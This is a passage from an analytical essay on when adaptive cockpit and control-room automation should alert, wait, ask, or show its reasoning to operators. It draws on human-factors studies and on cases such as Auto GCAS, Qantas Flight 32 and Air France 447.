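Asking the user first is often a good compromise. Suppose a question gains 3 if the user wants the help and loses 1 if not. With the same values for acting as before, the software should do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and about 0.92, and act without asking only above that. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.75 to about 0.92, but only if the user has time to answer.

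### What false alarms and misses do to users

Psychologists have tested whether wrong alerts make users ignore right ones, which they call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students answered a share of the alarms close to the share that were true.

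If users did the same at 4.5%, and could not tell true alerts from false ones, they would respond to about four of the 95 warranted alerts in the table. Users would then act on about 4% of events, even though the detector catches 95%. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and people with more at stake than students may respond more often.

Users learn to keep checking for themselves when software misses events, and to respond slowly or not at all to its alerts when it raises false alarms. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) reports an experiment in which 32 students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms also made the students less willing to rely on the aid when it was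 silent, while misses seemed to affect only their behaviour during silence.

One reason may be that users easily notice false alarms but often don't notice misses. The result favours designs that give no alert when the evidence is unclear, but only where the two errors do about as much harm as each other. Missing a fire does far more harm than a false alarm, so designers of a fire alarm should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

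Professional users do not always show the cry wolf effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts from real operations that warned American controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft, and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Often the controllers had already acted before the alert sounded.

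These controllers could check each alert against the same traffic the software was tracking, so a false alert did little harm and a true one often added nothing to what they already knew. More than half of the alerts were also true, which is far better than 4.5%. The study compared existing centres, which may have differed in other ways, but it gives good reason to think that false alarms do less harm when users can check them quickly. Hospital staff often cannot check alerts quickly, and they override many of them.

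### Is there a minimum reliability?

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies of aids that help people detect or diagnose problems, and estimated how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. The more reliable the aid, the more it helped, and the line fitted to the results crossed zero benefit at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, probably because busy people depend on an aid instead of checking it.

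The estimate is a useful warning that a poor aid can do harm, since one might expect people to ignore it. But it has serious weaknesses as a general minimum, because the 70% comes from a line through results for different tasks, and the break-even point should depend on how well people do alone. An aid that is right 65% of the time might help people who are right 55% of the time on their own, but would be a nuisance to people who are right 90% of the time.

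Other researchers have found that weak aids can help. In a simulation described in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (de Visser and Parasuraman, 2011), people supervised several robotic vehicles using software that recognised targets at low, medium or high reliability. Overall, the people and the software did better together than either did alone.

Reliability, the share of all cases that the aid gets right, is also the wrong measure for rare events. The software in the table is 98% reliable, but software that never gave an alert would be 99.9% reliable. The 70% figure is most relevant to aids that judge every case, such as whether an image contains a target, when both answers are common.

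### Trust after a bad start

Developers often release software early and improve it while people use it, as phone and web companies do. This works with expert users only if their trust rises as the software gets better. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether it does in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). In each of 300 trials, people had to identify the dominant colour and were given a recommendation by an automated aid.

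For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% over the trials, and their trust started high and fell with it. For another, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust also fell. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using a system only when it is reliable enough.

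The advice is sensible, but the experiments do not show where "reliable enough" begins. They used only two starting points, so the threshold could be anywhere between 50% and 70%, or could depend on the task. The 70% here does not support Wickens and Dixon's 70%, which describes performance rather than trust. The participants also had nothing to lose by distrusting the aid. A pilot who hears from colleagues that a later version works might try it, or might still refuse to use the aid.

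Rittenberg and colleagues also found that reliability affected trust more as people became more confident in their own ability. If the same holds outside the laboratory, experts will lose trust in a system more readily than beginners when it makes errors.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force had to deal with all these problems when it designed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for its fighters. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then gives control back. It is meant to prevent crashes in which the aircraft is working properly but the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the forces of a turn. Such crashes cause 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with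 the Air Force and NASA.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that ground collisions remained the Air Force's leading cause of aircraft loss after a decade of work on the technology. They attributed this mainly to nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned to "tune out" or avoided by switching the system off. A warning can be correct and still be a nuisance if the pilot already knows the ground is close and is about to pull up.

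The developers of Auto GCAS worked to three principles, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an effort to build open-source versions, explains that pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, leaving them unprotected. If such a system cannot confirm that its sensors are correct, or that a collision is imminent, it does nothing.

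This order makes sense over many flights, because the harm from an unnecessary pull-up includes the harm in every later emergency when the system is off. The simple version of Horvitz's rule leaves out that later harm. The order is hard to justify on a single flight, because an unnecessary pull-up is usually far less harmful than a pilot's death.

### Waiting until the last moment

To find out what counts as a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Pilots also rated their anxiety, so that researchers could tell if they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting margin the *nuisance budget*. It runs from the moment when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature to the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the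 ground.

Earlier efforts defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but this one used time. The height needed for a recovery varies greatly with speed and direction. Popular Science describes an incident in which the system acted at about 4,000 feet. The Air Force Safety Center explained that the aircraft's speed and flight path required an immediate response even at that height.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that Auto GCAS starts its recovery when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Test pilots told them that the system acts no sooner than the pilots themselves would.

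Waiting also deals with the base-rate problem. If the pilot is unconscious in one of 10,000 steep dives, then early in the dive the chance that any given pilot needs help is 1 in 10,000. By the last 1.5 seconds, nearly all the conscious pilots have pulled up. If only one of them is still diving, the chance that a remaining pilot needs help is 1 in 2. The chance rises because the pilots who didn't need help have shown it by pulling up, not because the software has become better at judging whether a pilot is conscious.

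A warning has to come earlier, because the pilot needs time to hear it, understand it and react. Expert users generally resist automation that takes over, but in this unusual case the authority to take over made the system less intrusive, because it could wait until almost every pilot would want it to act.

Few adaptive displays can wait until the last safe moment to act, as Auto GCAS does. Every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, so Auto GCAS does not have to infer the user's goal, and its developers can calculate the last safe moment from the aircraft's performance. A helicopter crew needs the threat map before it decides what to do, and designers cannot calculate the latest useful time to show it. They can still look for parts of the job where waiting a few seconds would do little harm and make the user's intention clearer.

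### What pilots thought of it

Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports early opposition to the system, including from fighter pilots. Koltai and colleagues found that some people in the Air Force believed the crashes it was meant to prevent "weed out the weak", and so good pilots would not need it.

Two papers, one by Koltai and colleagues and one by Lyons and colleagues, draw on surveys and interviews with 15 experimental test pilots. Lyons and colleagues conclude that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and the two arrows on their forward display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. They liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned in training. MUFASA's controllers also preferred solutions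 that matched their own, but one manoeuvre can suit all F-16 pilots because they have the same training.

Unlike typical users, these pilots had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years while it was under development, and most strongly agreed that they had good relations with its engineers and managers. In interviews, they gave their reasons for trusting the system, but it would take an experiment to show how much each reason mattered.

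Researchers then began a four-year field study of pilots in ordinary squadrons, which Wright-Patterson Air Force Base announced in *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports from the first year's interviews that F-16 pilots generally received the system well, though some factors reduced their trust. This is better evidence of acceptance because these pilots had no part in building the system.

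Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always step in may fly more aggressively. They suggest that the arrows could help by showing how much room is left. The system's reliability was estimated for pilots who fly as they did before they had it, and the system would be less safe for pilots who used it as a combat tool.

### Saves and nuisance activations

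Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli business gave the same totals as minimums when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Even the higher count may be out of date, since the Lockheed Martin page that gives it describes deliveries in 2019 and 2020 as still to come.

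Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. In two of the cases that Popular Science describes, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped, but the Safety Center judged that their own actions would have come too late. EurAsian Times reports a looser case, in which a disoriented F-22 pilot was descending towards the sea at 9,400 feet a minute when a warning sounded. The pilot recovered without the system taking control, but the Safety Center counted it as a save because the pilot would probably not have noticed in time without the warning.

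The developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past accident records. FAA VAIL Project states that no F-16 had such a collision in more than eight years after installation. However, a dozen emergencies are too few to confirm the 98% figure. A system that failed in one emergency out of five would still have a 7% chance of handling 12 in a row without failing (0.8<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.07).

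Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force Research Laboratory gives a count of nuisance activations, so nobody can calculate the positive predictive value from the public record. With 12 saves, 12 nuisance activations would make it 50%, and 108 would make it 10%. Even 50% is a demanding standard because the emergencies are so rare. Lockheed Martin says the system is on more than 600 Air Force F-16s, so a dozen saves over several years means that each aircraft needs saving about once in several hundred years of service. To reach 50%, each aircraft could have a nuisance activation only about that often.

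Military services are still buying the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will fit the system to two more types of aircraft. But commanders make those decisions, and pilots can still switch the system off. A record of how often pilots do so would most directly show whether the nuisance budget worked.

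## Choosing when and how the system speaks

Users often reject correct information that comes at a bad moment, as fighter pilots did with early ground warnings. Users have to look away from a task to read a message, and they can't tell whether it was worth reading until they have. If the message is new but could have waited, they may dismiss it to finish a radio call and then forget it.

Bad timing also gives users a reason to doubt the content of a message. If a colleague urges a pilot to check a gauge the pilot is already reading, the colleague has clearly not noticed what the pilot is doing. Users can fairly conclude the same about software that interrupts in this way, and wonder what else it has failed to detect.

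If designers don't address distracting alerts, users find cruder solutions. AIN's *FAA Warns about Muting TAWS Aural Alerts* (2023) describes how terrain alerts distract pilots who are deliberately flying low. Pilots often mute them, but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has warned against this because the weather may then worsen until the crew can no longer see the ground.

### Ways to deliver a message

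| Choice | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt at once | A few seconds' delay could be fatal | Users stop responding if the system does it for lesser matters |
| Give notice, then deliver | The user needs a moment to reach a stopping place | The notice is also an interruption |
| Wait for a break in the work | The message will still be useful in a minute or two | In an emergency there may be no break |
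| Group related messages | Several faults have one cause | An unrelated fault disappears into the group |
| Suppress what the user is already dealing with | The user's actions show that they know | The user is doing something similar for another reason |
| Stay silent | The user has nothing to do or decide | The user takes silence to mean that all is well |

How long a message can wait depends on how fast it loses value. Let *r* be the harm from each second of delay, *c* the cost of interrupting the user now, and *b* the lower cost of interrupting at the next natural break. Waiting is worthwhile if the break will come within *t* seconds, where

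*t* < (*c* − *b*) / *r*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interruption does 5 units of harm now and 1 at the end of a radio call, so waiting avoids 4. If a slow fuel imbalance does 0.1 units of harm per second, the message can wait up to 40 seconds for the call to end. If the aircraft is heading for a hillside and each second of delay does 10 units, the limit is 0.4 seconds and the system should interrupt. The software also has to predict when the break will come, which is another use for a task model. Since the prediction may be wrong, a waiting message needs a deadline.

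### An experiment on patience

*Automation etiquette* means the conventions of timing and manner that users expect a system to follow, as they would expect a competent colleague to. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, use the concept to explain why the crew of the Royal Majesty trusted a failed navigation system. A frayed antenna cable had cut off the ship's satellite position, and the autopilot carried on without correcting for wind and tide. A human navigator would have told the officers about the lost signal, but the equipment did not make the loss obvious, and the officers took the lack of a warning to mean nothing was wrong.

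Parasuraman and Miller then tested whether etiquette matters when a machine has no face, voice or personality. Sixteen people, both general aviation pilots and non-pilots, used a flight simulator, steering with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it displayed a text message advising which readings to check. Its advice was correct for either 60% or 80% of faults.

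A patient version of the aid gave five seconds' notice before each message. It withheld the message if the person was already making the check, and waited for them to finish one check before suggesting the next. An impatient version gave no notice, recommended checks that were already under way and urged people on to the next one too soon. One participant said the impatient version "really bugged me".

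People correctly diagnosed significantly more faults when the advice was more reliable. They also did significantly better with the patient version, at both levels of reliability. They did almost as well with patient advice that was right 60% of the time as with impatient advice that was right 80% of the time. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern.

This does not establish that patience is worth 20 points of reliability. Parasuraman and Miller found no significant difference between those two conditions, but with 16 participants they could easily have missed one. The patient version also differed from the impatient one in three ways, so the experiment can't show whether the notice, the waiting or the withheld messages helped most.

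Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four people to test whether any interruption would have done the same harm. The group received general reminders not to forget the engines. Some reminders came after a warning and never during a diagnosis, while the intrusive ones came without warning at any time. The intrusive reminders had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust. They concluded that people had objected to being nagged to hurry up with something they were already doing, not to the interruption itself.

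Four people are too few to rule out an effect of interruption. More reliable advice significantly improved their diagnosis and trust, so the group was large enough to reveal a strong effect but could have missed a weaker one. A simpler explanation than rudeness is that people can ignore a general reminder but have to compare a specific instruction with the check they are making, in case it differs. Either way, the designer should withhold advice that the user is already following.

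### When rudeness helped

A later study at Clemson University seems to contradict this result. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, analysed data from 204 students who did a matching task online. Half of them played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to pair the closest taxi and customer. The others played a battlefield commander and did the same task with friendly and enemy units, which was meant to feel more serious. An automated aid listed possible pairs and was right 60% or 80% of the time, as in the earlier experiment.

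Guyton varied the wording of the feedback after each answer. The polite version praised correct answers and apologised when an answer was wrong. The rude version only confirmed correct answers and blamed the student for mistakes, for example by saying that they had cost the company the fare. Students in the taxi task scored 68.9% with rude feedback and 64.3% with polite feedback. In the battlefield task, the scores were almost the same (65.3% and 65.6%).

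The advantage in the taxi task is less certain than Guyton's statistics suggest, because the analysis treats each student's four blocks of trials as if they came from four different people. The polite messages were also longer, and the rude version marked errors in red, so students may have benefited from feedback that was easier to take in rather than from the politeness itself.

Both studies found that reliable advice improves performance and that a machine's manner can affect people even when its advice is equally correct. Their results differ on which manner works better, but they tested different things. Parasuraman and Miller changed the timing of advice during the work, whereas Guyton changed the wording of comments after it, so the rude feedback never interrupted a decision. Guyton's result is therefore evidence against the general claim that pleasant wording improves performance,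 but it does not weaken the case for good timing.

In the battlefield task, students who received rude feedback reported a higher workload than those who received polite feedback. Guyton gives the rude group's average score as 362 in one place and 376 in another, compared with 338 for the polite group, so the size of the difference is unclear. Guyton suggests that neutral or slightly rude feedback might keep new users from becoming overconfident, particularly in critical tasks. The results give little support for this, since in the more serious task rude feedback raised reported workload without improving accuracy.

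### Can good manners win trust that a system does not deserve?

Parasuraman and Miller found that politeness can make up for bad advice. They expected some readers to find this disturbing, because a developer might "put on a nice face" instead of fixing the software. They replied that people performed best, and trusted the aid most, when it was both polite and reliable.

The reply shows that reliability is still worth the effort, but it doesn't address the concern about trust. People rated the patient aid higher than the impatient one, even though its advice was no more accurate. Some of that increase was justified, because an aid that doesn't get in the way is more useful, but the rest could lead people to accept wrong advice.

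Politeness could improve overall performance and still lead people to accept more wrong advice. In an invented example, an aid is right 60% of the time and people working alone are right half the time. If they follow 60% of its advice, regardless of whether it is right, they diagnose 56% of faults correctly. If politeness persuades them to follow 90%, they diagnose 59% correctly. But when the advice is wrong, their success rate falls from 20% to 5%. Parasuraman and Miller report one score for all faults, so their results can't show whether something similar happened. A better test would separately score the faults for which the advice was wrong.

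Rude feedback can be dangerous too. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, the published version of the Clemson study, reports that rude feedback made people rely more on the automation and feel less confident in themselves. Relying more on the automation improved their performance when it was at its most capable, but would do harm if the automation were poor.

The objection is strongest against manners unrelated to the work, such as praise and apologies. Good timing is different, because software can avoid repeating advice only if it can track, at least roughly, what the user is doing. Users are right to value that ability, but they would be wrong to assume that software which has it must also be good at diagnosing engines.

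### Qantas Flight 32

The worst timing is to deliver everything at once, as ECAM did on Qantas Flight 32. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, told Shorrock (*QF32*, 2019) that 40 checklists joined the queue in the first second after the engine failed and another 60 within minutes. A pilot in a simulator might deal with four. The alarm bell rang again each time the crew cancelled it, and they could not see how many checklists remained. De Crespigny eventually lost track of the state of the aircraft.

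The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, gives a less dramatic account than Mosier and colleagues of how the crew set the alerts aside. It reports that the crew spent about 50 minutes completing the initial procedures and only then assessed which systems still functioned. The crew did refuse some procedures during that time. For example, they stopped transferring fuel between tanks because they were no longer sure the fuel system was intact.

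De Crespigny's own description in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) fits this selective refusal. He recalls that the crew discussed every checklist before acting on it, and reconsidered every ten minutes whether to continue with the list or simply land. This was possible partly because five pilots were in the cockpit, two of them only for a routine check. A smaller crew might not have been able to both follow the checklists and think about them.

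Many of the messages were wrong. Debris had damaged about 650 wires, and the software often could not distinguish a lost signal from a reading of zero, so it showed some systems as healthier than they were and others as worse. Following some of the checklists would have added to the danger. *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), published on de Crespigny's website QF32.aero, describes this as garbage in, garbage out, and judges ECAM's odd behaviour unavoidable in the circumstances.

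But ECAM would have struggled even with good data, because it generally dealt with each fault separately. The aircraft had lost 65% of its roll control, and its fuel was out of balance in three ways. ECAM did not combine these facts to predict whether the pilots could still control the aircraft at landing speed. The pilots found out by slowing down and testing the controls at a safe height.

The stream of alerts also led the pilots to miss an emergency intercom call from the cabin crew, who could see the damaged wing and the leaking fuel. The call sounded a horn, which the pilots took for another ECAM warning and cancelled. According to the ATSB, this did not make the flight unsafe, but it delayed information that could have been important.

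De Crespigny is probably right that no software could have produced sound checklists from so many broken sensors, but the way the system presented the checklists would have been easier to improve. Forty checklists in one second are strong evidence of a common cause, and software can count checklists even when sensors have failed. It could then have stopped repeating the bell, shown the length of the queue and separated the few urgent actions from the rest.

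De Crespigny dealt with the faults by "inverting the logic", an idea borrowed from Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director who told the Apollo 13 team to concentrate on what was still working. De Crespigny described it to Flight Safety Australia as building "a Cessna out of the parts that are left". The crew needed enough fuel, wings, controls, wheels and brakes to land, a much shorter list than 100 faults. Unlike a list of faults, it also gets shorter as more things fail.

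ECAM still gave the crew information they needed, such as the instruction to wait until the nose wheel was on the ground before braking. Silencing it completely would have removed that instruction along with the misleading ones.

### Withholding alerts by phase of flight

Cockpit designers limit such floods by ranking alerts and blocking some under set conditions. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) divides alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories by how urgently the crew must know and respond. It advises against alerts for conditions the crew does not need to know about. A fault may need a higher rank in some phases of flight than in others.

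DOT (2013), a US Department of Transportation collection of cockpit design guidance, lists the inhibition of alerts during phases such as take-off as something to evaluate. During a fast take-off run, an alert about a minor fault might startle the crew into braking too late to stop on the runway, when it would be safer to take off and deal with the fault in the air. DOT also advises that one spoken or sounded alert should finish before another of equal or lower urgency begins.

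Phase of flight is a good basis for inhibition because it is easy to detect and pilots can learn the rule. But a fixed rule also blocks the alert on the rare occasion when it matters. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* warns of a nearby aircraft, and pilots must not manoeuvre because of it alone. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots learn to obey immediately. To reduce nuisance alerts, designers blocked resolution advisories below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

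On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was below that limit, approaching Washington to land, when it collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the airline crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. The system worked as designed and gave no order to climb or descend. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that such an order could have told the crew how to avoid the helicopter.

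The limit may have been reasonable when designers chose it, because a false order to descend is dangerous near the ground. But the balance of risks changes as technology improves. The newer version of the system, ACAS Xa, uses more precise position data and better algorithms, yet it had kept the old limits. When NTSB investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulations of ACAS Xa, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Wagner doesn't say how many extra nuisance orders the lower limit would cause, and regulators would also need that figure before choosing a new limit.

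### Alarm floods in process plants

A chemical plant or refinery has a similar problem when one failure sets off alarms in everything connected to it. An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Many of these alarms are accurate but useless because they report normal consequences of the first failure. If a pump stops, for example, flow downstream will drop, and an alarm for the low flow gives the operator no new information.

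Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by making each alarm depend on the plant's state. They define states such as starting up, running and shut down, and list the alarms that are relevant in each. When the software detects that a pump has stopped, it keeps the pump's alarm and suppresses the ones that normally follow. NuScale's plan to silence a reactor's alarms after an automatic shutdown works on this principle.

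This is intent estimation applied to a machine, and it can fail in similar ways. The software may identify the wrong state, or stay in the shutdown state after operators have restarted the pump. An expected alarm can also have an unexpected cause. For example, a low-level alarm is expected when a tank's supply pump stops, but the tank may also be leaking.

Restoring the low-level alarm would not solve that last problem, because it would sound after almost every shutdown, whether or not there was a leak. The operator needs a different alarm, such as one that sounds if the level falls faster than stopping the pump would cause. Software that can predict the effects of a shutdown can also report when they do not occur. If the flow stays high after the pump has supposedly stopped, either the pump is still running or a sensor is faulty.

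### When silence misleads

Suppressing an alert is most dangerous when the software does it because its data appear unreliable. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the software treated readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots.

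The rule made sense for a slow aircraft on the ground, but in the air it could make the warning misleading. If the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed could rise above 60 knots and set the warning off again. According to FLYING, the French investigators' final report recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

The warning stopped because the software no longer had valid data, but a pilot could easily take the silence to mean the stall was over. The officers on the Royal Majesty made the same kind of mistake. A system should therefore report when it loses the data it needs for an important alert.

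Designers can also silence an alert but keep its text. The operator then hears less noise but can still look through a list of what the software has suppressed. Nobody has time to read that list during an emergency, so an alert whose absence could kill someone should either be exempt from the suppression rules or come back automatically if the danger grows.

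## Showing what the system believes and letting users correct it

Adaptive software can hide alerts without notifying anyone. It can also infer what the user is trying to do and rearrange the screen to suit, without showing what it has inferred. Funk and Miller doubted that a fighter pilot would want such a system, even one that had never been wrong.

### The silent partner

Funk and Miller compare software that adapts based only on what it infers about the pilot's intent to a "strong but silent" crew member, who is capable and acts alone but explains nothing. Research on how airline crews work together has repeatedly found that such crew members do harm. Funk and Miller conclude that pilots should be able to tell the software what they intend, correct what it is doing, and see it respond. They call this critical for trust and acceptance, and "perhaps" critical for performance.

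The pilot's doubt is reasonable even if the software is perfect, because the pilot can't know that it is. Suppose the software has been right 100 times in a row. Software that is wrong 3% of the time would also get 100 in a row right about one time in 20 (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). Most of those 100 cases would also have been ordinary, and the pilot most needs help in unusual ones.

But people do trust some systems that don't show what they are doing, such as electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skids. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They contrast it with MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Boeing wrongly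 treated MCAS as fail-safe and left it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensors triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots struggled against it with nothing in the cockpit to explain what it was doing, and 346 people died.

A driver whose stability control stops working still has an ordinary car, but when MCAS failed, the pilots had to recognise what it was doing and counter it. An adaptive display also depends on its user when it fails, because only the user knows what they are trying to do and can catch a wrong guess about it.

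The thought experiment therefore gives a good reason to show users any inference they may have to correct, but it does not establish that they will do the job better as a result. The Army's helicopter trials don't show whether they will, because every version of the associate tested had task buttons. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), which comes closer to a direct test, reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals made collaboration seem better to people but did not improve performance.

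### Separating visibility from consent

Funk and Miller ask that users be able to see the system's reasoning and have a say in what it does. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, varied these separately. On a desktop simulator, 24 US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, tracked a target, answered warning lights, retuned radios and balanced fuel, all at the same time. The software estimated workload from the known demands of these tasks and offered help when the estimate was too high.

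In the "voluntary" sessions, the software suggested taking over a job and the pilot decided. In the "forced" sessions, the software took over the job, and the pilot could not refuse or take it back. In half the sessions of each type, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for acting, and let the pilot adjust some of the software's rules.

| Average result | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
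|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Radio score (out of 100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Having a choice helped pilots understand the situation and do better on the radio task, and their workload ratings hardly changed. Part of the gain in understanding may be memory, since one question asked which tasks the software had recently taken over, and a pilot who had pressed the switch would know. Pilots with a choice also spent less time watching the fuel task while the software ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpreted this as trust, but the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly with and without a choice. Some watching was also sensible, because the software did the task only about 80% as well as it could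 be done.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel raised workload, and they recommend hiding it during demanding flying. Their averages do not support this. With the panel, pilots multitasked more efficiently, responded better to the warning lights, and rated their workload about the same. The researchers had reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and they may have misread the direction of the result. Pilots did understand less with the panel, mainly when the software took over tasks without their consent. The experiment is good evidence for asking pilots' consent, but it only weakly supports hiding information from them.

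### What an interface can show

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 for military systems. It has three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current actions and goals, level 2 adds the reasons for them, and level 3 adds the system's predictions and how uncertain they are.

Suppose a cockpit assistant proposes landing at a different airport. A level 1 display would name the airport. Level 2 would add that a thunderstorm is approaching the original destination and that the aircraft has fuel for 50 more minutes. Level 3 would add that the aircraft should land with 30 minutes of fuel left and that the storm has a one-in-three chance of passing in time. A pilot who has just heard that the storm has turned away can see from the reasons that the proposal is out of date, but with a level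 1 display would have to guess why the assistant chose that airport.

An adaptive system should also show the task it has inferred the user is doing. This can be as short as a task name on a button, and users can check it at a glance because they already know what they are doing. Reasons and forecasts take longer to check because users may have to look up the weather or the fuel themselves.

The model is a useful list of things to consider, but it does not specify a display. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface. Two experiments on "level 2" may therefore have tested quite different screens. Skraaning's group judged in 2020 that the results were too inconsistent to validate the model.

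### What transparency improves

Some of the most realistic tests took place in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments there with licensed operating crews. Two examined automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). Making this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. The other experiment, in which software carried out whole operating procedures and reported on its work in separate displays, did not show this benefit.

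This may be because the displays met different needs. An operator whose pump will not start needs to know immediately that an interlock is holding it. An account of how software is getting through a procedure adds reading and may not change what the operator does next. Whatever the reason, Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that behaves like an agent, which includes most adaptive assistants.

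Reviews of the wider literature reach different but compatible conclusions about whether transparency helps. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 controlled experiments and saw a generally beneficial trend, though results varied by task and type of system. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined the effects on task performance from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency helps on average. Several small benefits mixed with a few failures can look like a trend to a reader and still leave the average effect too uncertain to establish a benefit.

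The effects of transparency also vary by outcome. In the studies that Skraaning and colleagues reviewed, understanding rarely improved, and only slightly when it did. Trust and performance improved more often, though not consistently. Workload mostly stayed the same, which is mildly encouraging because the usual objection to transparency is that it gives busy people more to read.

Newer experiments with students are more favourable. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 simulated missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. Half the missions came with a fuller display, which included graphs of how the software had scored each vehicle. With it, the students made better use of the advice, reached correct decisions faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the software more. *Calibrating reliance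 on automated advice* (2025) reports the same benefits. But the students in the 2024 experiment had nothing else to do and had up to 25 seconds for each choice. A controller watching a dozen aircraft would have less attention to spare for the graphs.

Explanations can also come before the work starts. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told people in advance which factors a ship collision-avoidance aid would consider. People then followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. An advance explanation takes no attention during the task, but it can only describe how the aid works in general, so it cannot reveal an error in a specific input, such as today's wind reading.

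### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

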